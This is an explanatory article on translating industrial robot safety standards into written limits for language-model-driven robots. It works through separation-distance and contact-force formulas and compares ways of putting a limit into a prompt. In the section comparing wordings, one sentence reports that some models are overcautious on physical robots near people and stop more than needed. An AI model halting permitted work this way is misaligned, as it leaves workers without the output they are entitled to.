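# Translating industrial robot safety standards into instructions for language-model-driven robots

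## The standards and the robots

Industrial robot safety standards are published rules for designing and installing robot arms so that they do not injure people working nearby. An arm that welds car bodies or stacks crates is heavy and fast enough to break bones, and for a long time the usual protection was a fence. Where people and robots share a space without a fence, the standards set numerical limits on how close the robot may come to a person, how fast it may move, and how much force it may apply to a given part of the body. The engineers who install the robot set these limits in fixed control software and check them with measuring instruments.

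Robots that run on language models complicate this arrangement. A large language model, or a related model that also takes in images, can accept a request in ordinary words, work out the steps and command an arm to carry them out. Anyone who can edit the model's prompt can also add a written limit, meaning a safety limit that reaches the model as text, such as a minimum distance the arm must keep from people. How useful a written limit is depends on what the standards require of a limit and where in the robot the text ends up.

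### Four documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes the four documents that matter most here. In February 2025, ISO revised both parts of one of these standards, ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer sells it, which ISO (2025) classes as "partly completed machinery" because an arm without a gripper, a workpiece or a job is not yet usable. The duties in Part 1 fall on the manufacturer, who must provide protections such as stopping functions, speed monitoring and safeguards against unexpected start-up.

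Part 2 covers what an integrator, which may be a specialist firm or the factory's own engineering department, builds around that arm. It defines a robot application as the arm with its tool, the workpieces, the supporting machinery and the task program (ISO, 2025). On a conventional line the task program is a fixed file, which the integrator can test before anyone enters the cell. A language model composes a new sequence of actions for each request, so part of what the integrator has to validate arguably does not exist until the robot is already at work. Part 2 also concerns the employer who runs the cell. Its catalogue page names users alongside manufacturers and integrators as the intended readers (ISO, 2025), and the standard sets out in detail the instruction handbook that users must receive.

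The third document, ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2016), is a 33-page technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, issued as a supplement to the previous edition of ISO 10218. ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) is broader. It covers the parts of a control system that protect people, in machinery of every kind from small kitchen machines to presses, and provides a method for designing those parts and grading their reliability. Its scope explicitly excludes specifying which protective functions a particular machine needs and at what grade. Those requirements have to come from the standard for that type of machine or from a risk assessment. Where the robot standard and ISO 13849-1 differ, the robot standard prevails.

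None of the four is law. ISO standards are voluntary and gain force through legislation, contracts and national adoption. The United States adopted the previous edition of ISO 10218 as R15.06, and Canada adopted it as Z434. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reported that work on adopting the new edition was under way in both countries.

ISO 10218 also covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and where the people near the robot are working adults. Part 2 does not apply to household robots, medical robots or service robots that the public can approach, and it leaves out the hazards that arise when an arm travels on a mobile platform. It therefore excludes much of what robotics companies demonstrate, such as a machine that fetches a snack across a living room, but it covers an arm on a factory bench, whether or not a language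 model commands the arm.

### Why the numbers come second

Before an integrator can use any limit, someone has to carry out a risk assessment. This means going through the life of the machine, listing the ways it could hurt a person, estimating how bad and how likely each one is, and deciding which risks need reducing. The value of the limit depends on the result. In Part 2, ISO gives the example that one handling application may carry a hot metal bolt and another a large box of paper tissues. The same arm at the same speed presents different dangers in the two cases, and a limit on contact force would not address the bolt's hazard, which is heat.

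Once the risks have been identified, another general standard, ISO 12100, sets the order of remedies, with inherently safe design first, safeguards second, and information for people last, for whatever risk remains. *The SISTEMA Cookbook 6* (Apfeld, Hauke and Otto, 2015), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, applies this order to a lathe. The cooling lubricant might ignite, so the designer chooses one that does not burn. The moving axes might crush a hand, and design cannot remove that risk, so opening the safety door stops all movement. Untrained people might try to set up the machine, which neither design nor a door can prevent, so only trained staff get the key to the mode switch.

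A written limit resembles that last remedy in that it works only if the recipient interprets it correctly and acts on it. The parallel is inexact, since the remedy in ISO 12100 is meant for human readers and a language model is a component of the machine. Still, the resemblance is a reason to be wary of any design that uses a prompt in place of a safeguard.

### A light curtain and an arm

A light curtain is a row of light beams across an opening, such as the open side of a robot cell. When a worker reaches through and breaks a beam, the arm stops before the hand can reach it. This is a safety function, which ISO 12100 defines as a function of the machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Apfeld and colleagues recommend specifying any safety function by its triggering event, its reaction and the dangerous part of the machine, which here are the broken beam, the stop and the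 arm. The curtain detects the hand, a logic unit interprets the signal, and a power control element stops the motors. The curtain must also be far enough away for the arm to stop in time, so its position depends on the curtain's reaction time and the arm's stopping time.

ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of this chain with a performance level, from a (the least demanding) to e. To find the level that a function requires, the assessor estimates how severe an injury would be, how often and for how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. The door on the lathe required level c. ISO concedes that such estimates vary because the criteria are partly subjective. The levels correspond to rates of dangerous failure per hour for the whole chain, from the beam to the motor supply, so an unreliable relay can lower the level even if the light curtain is excellent.

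A device or function is safety-rated when its makers have designed and validated it to a stated performance level or to a safety integrity level, the corresponding scale in the standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An ordinary webcam with software that halts the arm whenever it detects a hand is not safety-rated, even if on most days it would seem to work as well as the light curtain. Nobody has established how often it fails to detect a hand or whether the system detects its own faults, so the integrator cannot count it as the required protection. The light curtain with its fixed logic is an engineered safeguard, meaning hardware or fixed software that enforces a limit regardless of what a model outputs.

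A function is a safety function if its failure can immediately increase risk, regardless of how the product is labeled. If workers depend on a language model to stop the arm when they approach, the model is performing a safety function without a performance level, because its failure would immediately increase their risk.

### What changed in 2025

The 2016 specification had "collaborative robots" in its title, and manufacturers still sell arms as "cobots". Both parts of the 2025 edition avoid the term "collaborative robot". ISO now holds that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. A collaborative application is a robot task in which a person may be in the robot's working space while it moves. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a critical review of the contact limits, links the change to the danger that people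 who believe a cobot is safe by design may neglect the other controls. Even a light, rounded arm becomes more dangerous when it holds a knife.

The 2016 specification described four ways for a person and a robot to work together:

- Safety-rated monitored stop: the robot stands still, under supervision by its safety system, while the person is in the shared space.
- Hand guiding: the person leads the arm by means of a hand-operated device.
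- Speed and separation monitoring: the robot keeps far enough from the person, for its current speed, that it can stop before contact.
- Power and force limiting: contact may happen, but its force and pressure stay below limits set for each part of the body.

Part 1 of the new edition lists hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting as capabilities for collaborative applications. The general safety functions still include monitoring that the robot stays stopped, under the name "monitored-standstill".

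Accounts differ on how much of ISO/TS 15066 went into the new edition. The foreword to Part 2 describes the collaborative requirements as formerly the content of the specification, which seems to mean all of them, but the introduction is more exact and mentions only most of the requirements. The contact limits almost certainly carried over. Zanella and colleagues find that the methods for power and force limiting went unchanged into Annex M of Part 2, and they treat the two documents as technically equivalent on this point. ISO (2016) still lists the specification as published, last confirmed in 2022 and now due for revision.

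ISO marks each annex of a standard as normative, which makes it part of the requirements, or informative, which makes it guidance. In Part 2, Annex L, on the separation distance, is normative. Annex M, on contact limits, is informative, as was the annex that held those limits in 2016. An integrator who claims conformity and relies on separation must therefore use the distance method, but the contact limits are not binding by themselves. A clause in the body of the standard can still require the use of an informative annex. In Part 2, such a requirement would belong in the clause on power and force limiting or the one on verifying biomechanical limits, so anyone who wants to depart from the values in Annex M should check those two clauses first.

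The revision also loosened the rule on reliability. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the older standards required performance level d, with a particular fault-tolerant architecture, for safety functions in general. The new edition assigns a default level to each function, and the designer may either adopt it or carry out a comprehensive risk assessment. This partly meets the wishes of the German occupational safety and standards commission (KAN). While the revision was pending, KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* opposed any rigid level and argued for deriving it from the risk. IBF Solutions describes the annex with the default levels as informative, but ISO's table of contents, the more authoritative source, marks Annex C, on the performance of safety functions, as normative.

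### From the prompt to the motor

A language-model-driven robot usually has several layers of control. The top layer is the planner, a language or vision-language model that uses instructions and images to select the robot's next step. Below it, a vision-language-action model (or action model) turns images and an instruction directly into robot motion. A motion controller, normally the robot manufacturer's own, converts that motion into motor commands and keeps the joints on their path. A cell built to the standards also has a safety controller, which monitors the light curtains, scanners and joint speeds and stops the arm when a limit is crossed.

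Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a current example of a planner. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced it on 30 July 2026 as a "high-level brain" that plans a task and hands the motion to an action model. The specification in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and text as the only output. Text alone cannot turn a motor, so developers declare tools, which are functions the model can call by name. One tool may be a navigation program and another an action model. The planner calls the action model with an instruction such as "pick up the housing on the left", watches the video feed to judge whether the step succeeded, and then moves to the next step or tries again.

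Google DeepMind also makes action models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented one generation on the day ER 2 came out. By 10 November that generation had a successor, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) described as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Developers can connect ER 2 to any action model, which is convenient for them but makes safety harder to assess, because good behaviour with one action model is weak evidence of good behaviour with another.

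The layers differ in what text reaches them and how often they run. The rates below are typical orders of magnitude, and individual robots vary. Hansen and Xu describe ER 2's latency as sub-second but give no fixed rate.

| Layer | Text that can reach it | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | System prompt, tool descriptions, user requests, results from tools, writing in view of the camera | Around once a second, sometimes faster |
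| Action model | The instruction from the planner | A few to some tens of times a second |
| Motion controller | None; it takes numerical targets | Hundreds of times a second, up to about a thousand |
| Safety controller | None; the integrator sets its parameters | Continuous, with reactions in milliseconds |

The system prompt is the standing text that a developer places before every exchange, and it is the obvious place for a written limit. A tool description describes what a function does and what values it accepts, so a developer can also put a limit there, beside the command it concerns. The user request arrives during work, typed or spoken, and may conflict with the limit, as when a worker who is behind schedule asks the robot to hurry. ER 2 can also search the web and read labels and instruments through the camera, which brings in words that neither the developer nor the user wrote.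 The model receives all of this in the same input as the system prompt.

The action model receives only the planner's instruction, so if the planner leaves out the distance to keep, the action model has no written limit. The motion controller and the safety controller do not take text as input, so a written limit can affect the arm only by changing the output of the planner or the action model. If the safety controller holds the same limit as a parameter, it will enforce that limit regardless of the prompt.

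Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and restarts it automatically once the area is clear. The light curtain does roughly the same thing. Their evidence is benchmark results for the model, whereas a performance level would have to cover everything from the camera to the motor supply, including the restart. Apfeld and colleagues note that some safety functions need a deliberate manual reset, for instance where a worker can step behind the door and out of sight.

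Anyone who wants to move a limit from a standard into a prompt therefore needs to find out whether text can express it, since the distance to keep may change with the speed of the arm. They also need to find out whether the model will follow the limit, even when a worker asks for more speed, and whether anyone can verify this reliably enough to let a person stand next to the robot.

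## Deriving the numeric limits from a standard

ISO 10218-2 gives a formula for how far a robot must stay from a person, and integrators fill in the speeds, delays and measurement errors of their cell. The speed at which an arm may touch someone also comes from a formula that they fill in. A few numbers can be used unchanged, such as the 250 mm/s maximum that Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) list for the "reduced speed" safety function in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. Most of the others, including the force and pressure limits for 29 body regions, are inputs to a calculation.

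Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, treat a derived limit as a conclusion of the safety analysis rather than a setting, so that no one relaxes it to quiet a nuisance alarm. If an arm stops too often because people keep coming within 1.1 m of it, the remedy is to change the factors that produced the 1.1 m limit, such as the arm's speed or brakes, and recalculate.

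### The distance to keep

A light curtain in front of a fixed machine is the simplest case. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such devices, gives the distance from the curtain to the hazard as S = K·T + C. T is the time from a beam being broken to the machine stopping, and K is the speed at which a person is assumed to approach. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a feasibility study of a humanoid behind a light curtain, gives K as 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. C is how far a hand can get through the beams before the curtain detects it, and equals 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain can detect. If d is 30, C is 128 mm. The study also points out that the humanoid, like any moving robot, can move toward the curtain, so the gap closes at the sum of the person's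 and the robot's speeds.

The formula for speed and separation monitoring therefore has terms for the robot's own motion. It comes from ISO/TS 15066 and now stands in Annex L of ISO 10218-2. With constant speeds, the protective separation distance, which is the smallest distance between person and robot that still leaves the robot time to stop, is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

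Here v_h is the person's speed toward the robot and v_r is the robot's speed toward the person. T_r is the reaction time. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) include in it the scanner's response time, the controller's cycle time and the time the brakes take to engage. T_s is the time the arm then takes to stop.

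In an example cell, an arm moves at 1.0 m/s toward a person who approaches at 1.6 m/s. The safety system reacts in 0.1 s, and the arm then needs 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop.

| Term | What it covers | Example cell |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | The person's movement until the arm is still | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| v_r·T_r | The arm's movement before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | The arm's movement while it brakes | 0.15 m |
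| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m, together with the two terms below |
| Z_d | Error in the measured position of the person | |
| Z_r | Error in the known position of the robot | |
| **S** | **Protective separation distance** | **1.09 m** |

More than half of the total comes from the person's own walking. Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m, because the person and the robot both keep moving. Any delay that a language model adds to the loop would add to the reaction time in full.

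The calculated distance also applies only to a particular moment. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces the specification's notation, S_p(t0), where t0 is the present moment, and *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* describes a distance that the system updates after each movement of the robot or the person. The 1.09 m applies while the arm moves toward the person at 1.0 m/s, and a different distance applies when the arm slows down or turns away.

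### The same cell at half the speed

Halving the arm's speed does not halve the separation distance, and the size of the reduction depends on the brakes. The example cell's stopping figures fit a constant deceleration of about 3.3 m/s². Under constant deceleration, which Bajrami and colleagues also assume, stopping time is proportional to speed and stopping distance is proportional to speed squared. At 0.5 m/s the arm would stop in 0.15 s and just under 0.04 m. The person would cover 0.40 m before the arm stopped, and the arm would travel 0.05 m before braking, which gives a separation distance of 0.69 m.

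Some controllers may instead take the same 0.3 s to stop from any speed. The person then still covers 0.64 m, the arm needs 0.075 m to brake, and the distance comes to 0.97 m. An integrator needs the robot's stopping data to tell which of the two figures applies at half speed.

The calculation can also run in reverse, from a measured distance to a permitted speed. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) give the formula solved for speed in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. In the example cell, it permits about 0.65 m/s when the person is 0.80 m away and no motion inside 0.36 m. They object that this classical formula makes the robot halt more often than necessary because it assumes the person walks at constant velocity. Their controller, one of several methods for keeping a robot within such limits, takes the person's acceleration into account.

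The same formula gives quite different distances for other cells. Yang and colleagues get a longer distance in an example with the same speeds as the example cell, but with slower reactions, weaker brakes and wider margins. The parameters that Parma and colleagues used for a UR10e arm also give a longer distance at 1.0 m/s. In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026) calculated a shorter distance for two small UR5 arms that place blocks on a table beside people.

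| Cell | Person | Robot | Reaction | Stopping time | C + Z_d + Z_r | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example cell | 1.6 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0.10 s | 0.30 s | 0.20 m | 1.09 m |
| Example cell, half speed | 1.6 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.10 s | 0.15 s | 0.20 m | 0.69 m |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.6 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0.20 s | 0.50 s | 0.33 m | 1.90 m |
| Parma and colleagues, at 1.0 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.40 s | 0.25 m | 1.48 m |
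| Zhang and colleagues | 0.8 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 0.08 s | 0.15 s | 0.12 m | 0.35 m |

Zhang and colleagues call their 0.35 m distance conservative, but it depends heavily on their choice of 0.8 m/s for the speed of the human hand, which they justify by the size of the workspace. With the 2.0 m/s that ISO 13855 assumes for a reaching hand, the distance would be 0.63 m. Their camera also tracks the hand only ten times a second, so a position can be 0.1 s old before the controller's 0.08 s reaction time begins. These choices are understandable for a laboratory experiment, but using the 0.35 m in another cell would mean adopting them there too.

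The inputs can also change within a single cell. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a person measured at 2.0 m should be outside the required distance of 1.90 m. Once they account for that day's load, wear and dirty sensor, the clearance is about −0.86 m, even though nobody changed the limit or the program.

In production, the safety distance is often still fixed. Bajrami and colleagues studied two working cells in which a laser scanner monitors a fixed protective field, and every configuration of that field has to pass acceptance testing. For one cell, they proposed cutting the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m after recording where the operators stood. A shorter distance requires either a slower arm or harder braking, and with a heavy payload, the drives, the fixture and the workpiece limit how hard the arm can brake. The participating companies were reluctant to change a safety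 concept that had already passed, because any modification requires a new risk assessment.

### From a pain threshold to a speed

Power and force limiting requires converting the tabulated force and pressure limits into a speed limit, because the arm must be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone.

The conversion treats the robot as one mass, m_R, the body part as another, m_H, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. Suppose the robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). At that instant the force is at its peak, and the kinetic energy that has gone into the spring is ½μv². The quantity μ is called the reduced mass:

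μ = (1/m_R + 1/m_H)⁻¹

A spring under a force F stores the energy F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal and solving for the speed gives the limit:

v = F/√(μk)

Zanella and colleagues, who give this derivation step by step, note that ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same limit by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not rebound. They show that the assumption is unnecessary because the load has already peaked by the time any rebound could start.

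The specification defines the robot's mass, m_R, as the payload plus half the total mass of the moving parts. If the arm in the example cell has 20 kg of moving parts and carries 2 kg, m_R is 12 kg.

The force limit depends on whether the contact is transient, where the arm briefly strikes a body part that can recoil, or quasi-static (clamping), where the arm keeps pressing the body part against something such as a table. The underlying measurements, which Zanella and colleagues trace to a study of 100 healthy adults at the University of Mainz, recorded the onset of pain under slow pressure. To cover impacts, the specification doubles the permitted values, except for the skull, forehead and face, where the transient limit equals the clamping limit.

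For the hand, ISO/TS 15066 gives an effective mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a transient limit of 280 N, which result in a reduced mass of 0.57 kg and a permitted speed of about 1.35 m/s. For the chest, it gives 40 kg, 25 N/mm and 280 N, which result in a reduced mass of 9.2 kg and a permitted speed of about 0.58 m/s. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022) uses the same three constants for the hand. For the back, it uses 40 kg, 35 N/mm and 420 N, which would permit 0.74 m/s in the example cell.

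The speed limit is higher for the hand than for the chest because the hand is light. The arm knocks it aside and little energy goes into the tissue, whereas the trunk stays in place and absorbs far more. At its working speed of 1.0 m/s, the example arm would be within the limit for a free hand but well over the limit for a chest. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, integrators usually handle such differences by running the arm at one constant speed that suits the most restrictive collision possible at that workplace.

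The speed in the formula is the relative speed of robot and person, and the derivation treats the person as stationary only for convenience. If a worker's hand moves toward the arm at 0.5 m/s, the arm can move toward the hand at no more than 0.85 m/s without exceeding the 1.35 m/s limit. A worker who walks hand first into the arm at 1.6 m/s, the speed assumed in the separation formula, exceeds the limit even if the arm is still, so no limit on the robot can prevent this.

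### The pinned hand

A robot arm can briefly strike a hand resting on a workbench from above, and the bench keeps the hand from recoiling. Most collaborative arms detect such a contact and back away, so the load may last only a fraction of a second. Kirschner and colleagues found that ISO/TS 15066 has no consistent name for this case. The specification first defines contact as transient if the body part can recoil and quasi-static if it can't. Later it adds that transient contact must also be short and quasi-static contact must also be prolonged, so a short blow to a trapped hand fits neither definition. Kirschner and colleagues cite a white paper from the certification group TÜV AUSTRIA that counts a contact as transient if it lasts at most half a second and the person can then withdraw.

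An integrator can thus apply the transient or the clamping limit to the pinned hand, and can use either the hand's own mass or an infinite mass, which represents a body part that cannot move. For the example cell, the four combinations give these speeds:

| Mass of the body part | Force limit | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from ISO/TS 15066 | Transient, 280 N | 1.35 m/s | 0.58 m/s |
| Value from ISO/TS 15066 | Clamping, 140 N | 0.68 m/s | 0.29 m/s |
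| Infinite | Transient, 280 N | 0.30 m/s | 0.51 m/s |
| Infinite | Clamping, 140 N | 0.15 m/s | 0.26 m/s |

The permitted speed for the hand varies ninefold, and the body part with the lower limit changes. The hand's low mass allows a higher speed only when the hand is free to move. When it cannot move, its stiff tissue gives it the lower limit of the two.

Kirschner and colleagues tested the readings on four commercial arms, using a measuring device that imitates the stiffness of the body part. Treating the pinned hand as free gave speed limits of 1.25 to 1.29 m/s, which they did not test because they expected forces above the 500 N that the device could bear. Treating the hand's mass as infinite lowered the limits to between 0.28 and 0.40 m/s, which should have kept the force at 280 N. At a central position in the workspace, the arms produced between 289 and 427 N. At an outer position,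 three of the four were close to or below 280 N, and the fourth reached 292 N.

The published speeds are about 7 to 10 percent lower than the formula gives with the constants listed in the paper. Arms moving at the formula's speeds would presumably have hit harder, so the conclusion that the formula should not be used to predict impact forces on a pinned hand looks sound. For the back, however, the model mostly predicted more force than the device measured.

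The 2025 edition may not have settled the matter. Kirschner and colleagues judged that a 2020 draft, which moved the definitions into footnotes, still did not separate the cases adequately. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the published edition classifies contacts by whether the body part can recoil, which would put the pinned hand under the clamping limit however brief the blow. In 2026, however, Zanella and colleagues still described transient contact as lasting less than half a second. Where a hand could be trapped, the cautious reading is to apply the clamping limit and treat the hand's mass as infinite, which restricts the example arm to 0.15 m/s.

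Integrators can avoid the dispute by taking measurements, but this takes time. The new edition requires measurement anyway. According to Hartmann and colleagues, clause 6.3.3 requires the integrator to measure forces and pressures in contact events. They also report that clause 5.14.6.1 refers to Annex M, which makes the contact limits there an essential reference for setting the safety functions. The calculated speed then serves as a first guess for testing. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find a compliant speed for one contact point and one body part, and they estimate more than five hours for three points and two body parts. A cell whose task changes every week would spend much of its time in testing.

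### What the contact model leaves out

Zanella and colleagues do not reject the contact model, but they show how much depends on quantities that the specification fixes by convention. The robot's mass is the clearest case. The mass that a person feels in a collision varies with the arm's pose and the direction of the blow, and robotics has a standard expression for it:

m_u(q) = (uᵀ Λ⁻¹(q) u)⁻¹

In this expression, q is the joint angles, u is the direction of contact, and Λ is the arm's inertia at the point of contact. The rule of half the moving mass plus the payload gives one number for all poses. For the Franka Emika arm, that number is 5.5 kg, while Kirschner and colleagues calculated 2.9 kg from the arm's dynamics. Here the fixed number is too cautious, but in poses where the effective mass at the point of contact is greater than the fixed number, the permitted speed is too high.

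However, a more accurate mass does not fix the prediction for a pinned hand. When Kirschner and colleagues used 2.9 kg in the formula, the Franka arm's speed limit rose from 0.40 m/s to 0.55 m/s, and the measured force rose to 413 N at the central position. They suspect that a usable model would also need the arm's contact sensitivity and braking distance.

Some of the values for the human body are also conventions. The specification sets the effective mass of the thigh at 75 kg, the weight of a whole body, rather than its anatomical mass of about 9.8 kg, because a standing person's leg is not free to recoil. For clamping, by contrast, the specification halves the force limit but leaves the moving masses in the formula unchanged. Zanella and colleagues argue that this approach, shown in the second row of the table above, may underestimate the risk. In the example cell, it permits 0.68 m/s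 against a pinned hand, more than four times the speed permitted when the hand is treated as immovable.

Contact area also affects the safe speed, because the tables limit pressure as well as force. According to Zanella and colleagues, the tabulated forces assume a contact area of no more than 1 cm², and an integrator who can show that the real area is 2 cm² may double the speed. This holds where pressure is the binding limit, but a wide, padded surface that meets the pressure limit could still exceed the separate force limit. A gripper with a narrow edge or a workpiece with a sharp corner reduces the contact area and therefore the safe speed.

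The largest effect comes from not knowing which part of the body the arm might hit. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a Franka arm without a tool, averaged over poses and directions. The limit was about 1.55 m/s for the chest and 0.22 m/s for the face. Using the specification's fixed robot mass lowered the face limit to 0.15 m/s, and allowing for clamping lowered it to 0.10 m/s. A system that cannot tell a chest from a face has to apply the lowest figure everywhere, which is less than a tenth of the chest limit. That ratio is more useful here than the speeds themselves, which are not comparable with those of the example cell because the Franka arm is lighter and the paper's speeds for contact with the hand are higher than a 280 N limit would give.

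### What has to accompany the number

The figures 1.09 m and 0.58 m/s mean little without the conditions that produced them, including the two points between which distance is measured. Bajrami and colleagues use the smallest distance between the operator and the robot, and the speed of the fastest point on the arm. Zhang and colleagues measured from the tip of the arm to the nearest tracked point on the hand, so the robot's elbow could come closer to a person without changing the measured distance. A tool or a long workpiece also moves the end point.

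Calculating a contact speed limit requires the body part, whether that part can be trapped, the pose of the arm, and the payload. If the example arm picks up 10 kg instead of 2 kg, the limit for the chest falls from 0.58 to 0.48 m/s, while the limit for a free hand hardly changes. The heavier load may also reduce the arm's deceleration when braking. If that deceleration drops from 3.3 to 2.5 m/s², the separation distance increases from 1.09 to 1.30 m.

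Stopping data must come from the arm under the load and conditions in which it will be used. For some machines, nobody can yet supply such data with confidence. In the humanoid study, stopping time depends on the balancing software and on where the robot is in its stride, so the study presents its distance as a bound based on the worst measured stop and does not claim a certified separation.

The last requirement is the sensor error. The example cell allows a total of 0.2 m for intrusion and both position errors. If the planner estimates distance from a camera image and is off by 0.3 m, that error alone exceeds the allowance, and a person who appears to be 1.09 m away may be 0.79 m away.

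The 2025 edition already requires integrators to write down much of this. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instruction handbook for a collaborative application must now state the effective masses, contact areas and biomechanical limits if the cell relies on contact limits, and the stopping distances and number of persons if it relies on separation. The handbook must also give the response time and parameter settings for every safety function.

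## Writing the limits as instructions

Many requirements in the standards do not concern anything the planner decides. If an integrator pasted all the limits for the example cell into the planner's system prompt, together with the clauses behind them, much of that text would have no effect.

### Four kinds of requirement

Fixed rules of conduct are the easiest to write down. For example, a robot that can carry 10 kg in each arm should use both arms for heavier objects and lift nothing over 20 kg. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, gave vision-language models this rule as a system instruction. The rule never changes and concerns a choice the planner makes, so a sentence or two can express it fully. The planner still has to find out an object's weight, and a camera image gives only indirect evidence of it.

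A separation distance also affects the planner's choices, but it depends on the robot's state. In the example cell it is 1.09 m at 1.0 m/s, 0.69 m at half that speed, and 1.30 m at full speed with a 10 kg load, which weakens the braking. A prompt can include a method for calculating the current distance, but not the distance itself. To use the method, the planner needs live measurements of the arm's speed, its load and the distance to the nearest person. Without them, even a model that follows every instruction can get the separation distance wrong.

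Hardware reliability requirements cannot be translated into instructions. If the risk assessment calls for a protective stop with performance level d, adding "the stop function must have performance level d" to the prompt does not make the stop more reliable, because the level applies to the stop circuit, not the planner's choices. Jindal and colleagues suggest that closing the gaps they found in models' safety reasoning will enable AI systems to meet standards such as ISO 13849-1. That seems too optimistic, because better reasoning does not change the rest of the circuit.

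The standards also require people to assess the risks, measure contact forces and validate the finished cell. A prompt can include the results of this work, such as a list of permitted tasks, but it cannot replace the work itself. A model told to assess the risks before each task may well produce sensible remarks, but the integrator would still not have validated the cell. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, similarly argues that ASIMOV-Agentic, Google DeepMind's benchmark for robot planners, covers a model's behaviour under test conditions but does not certify the whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. In the model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind goes further and forbids using the model for safety-critical work in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. That ban arguably covers relying on a written limit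 to protect a worker.

### One limit in four wordings

The separation distance is the hardest of the translatable requirements, and an integrator could write it into a prompt in at least four ways:

- Paraphrased clause: "Keep far enough from every person that the arm can stop before contact. Allow for the speeds of the person and the arm, the reaction time, the stopping distance and measurement errors."
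- Single worst-case number: "Do not move the arm while any person is within 1.09 m of any part of it."
- Table: "Nearest person at least 1.09 m away: up to 1.0 m/s. At least 0.88 m: up to 0.75 m/s. At least 0.69 m: up to 0.5 m/s. At least 0.52 m: up to 0.25 m/s. Closer than that: stop."
- Tool call: "Before each motion, call get_speed_limit and do not exceed the speed it returns. If the call fails, stop."

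The distances in the table come from the separation formula. If the arm brakes at a constant rate, the example cell's figures reduce the formula to

S = 0.36 + 0.58v + 0.15v²

where v is the arm's speed toward the person in metres per second and S is in metres. The table rounds each distance up to the next centimetre.

The differences show when a worker stands 0.80 m from the arm. The paraphrased clause names every factor in the formula but gives no values. The planner can't know how well the brakes work, so it would have to guess, and might guess differently the next time. If the integrator adds the values, the planner can set S to 0.80, solve the quadratic and get a speed limit of 0.65 m/s. Current models solve such equations easily, but the worker may start walking while the model calculates, and nothing in the cell checks the answer.

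With a single number, the planner has only one comparison to make. But the limit also stops the arm for a worker at 0.80 m, where the formula would let it move at 0.65 m/s. If the worker's normal station is there, the arm stands idle all shift. If the arm sometimes carries 10 kg, 1.09 m is too short for the worst case, and raising the limit to 1.30 m would cause more stops. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *LEASH* that some models are already overcautious on physical robots when people are present, although they work smoothly in similar simulated scenes. A wide fixed limit would make them stop even more, and would give someone under production pressure a reason to lower the number in the prompt.

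With the table, the arm keeps moving at 0.5 m/s, a little slower than the formula allows. The planner has to find the right row but doesn't have to calculate anything. The table doesn't account for the load, so the integrator would need a second one for heavy parts. With 10 kg in the gripper, a speed of 0.5 m/s requires 0.78 m instead of 0.69 m. The planner must also be able to set the speed, so it can't use the table if it can only send an action model instructions like "pick up the housing".

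The tool call moves the arithmetic into an ordinary program, which can read the load and the scanner and return 0.65 m/s. The integrator can test that program and track its versions. But the returned speed goes out of date quickly. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in half a second, so a limit fetched at the start of a five-second motion may be wrong for most of it.

| Wording | Conditions lost | Arithmetic left to the planner | Arm speed with a worker at 0.80 m |
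|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased clause | Every value | The whole formula, with inputs missing | Unpredictable |
| Single number | Speed, load | One comparison | Stopped |
| Table | Load | One lookup | 0.5 m/s |
| Tool call | None while the value is fresh | One comparison | 0.65 m/s |

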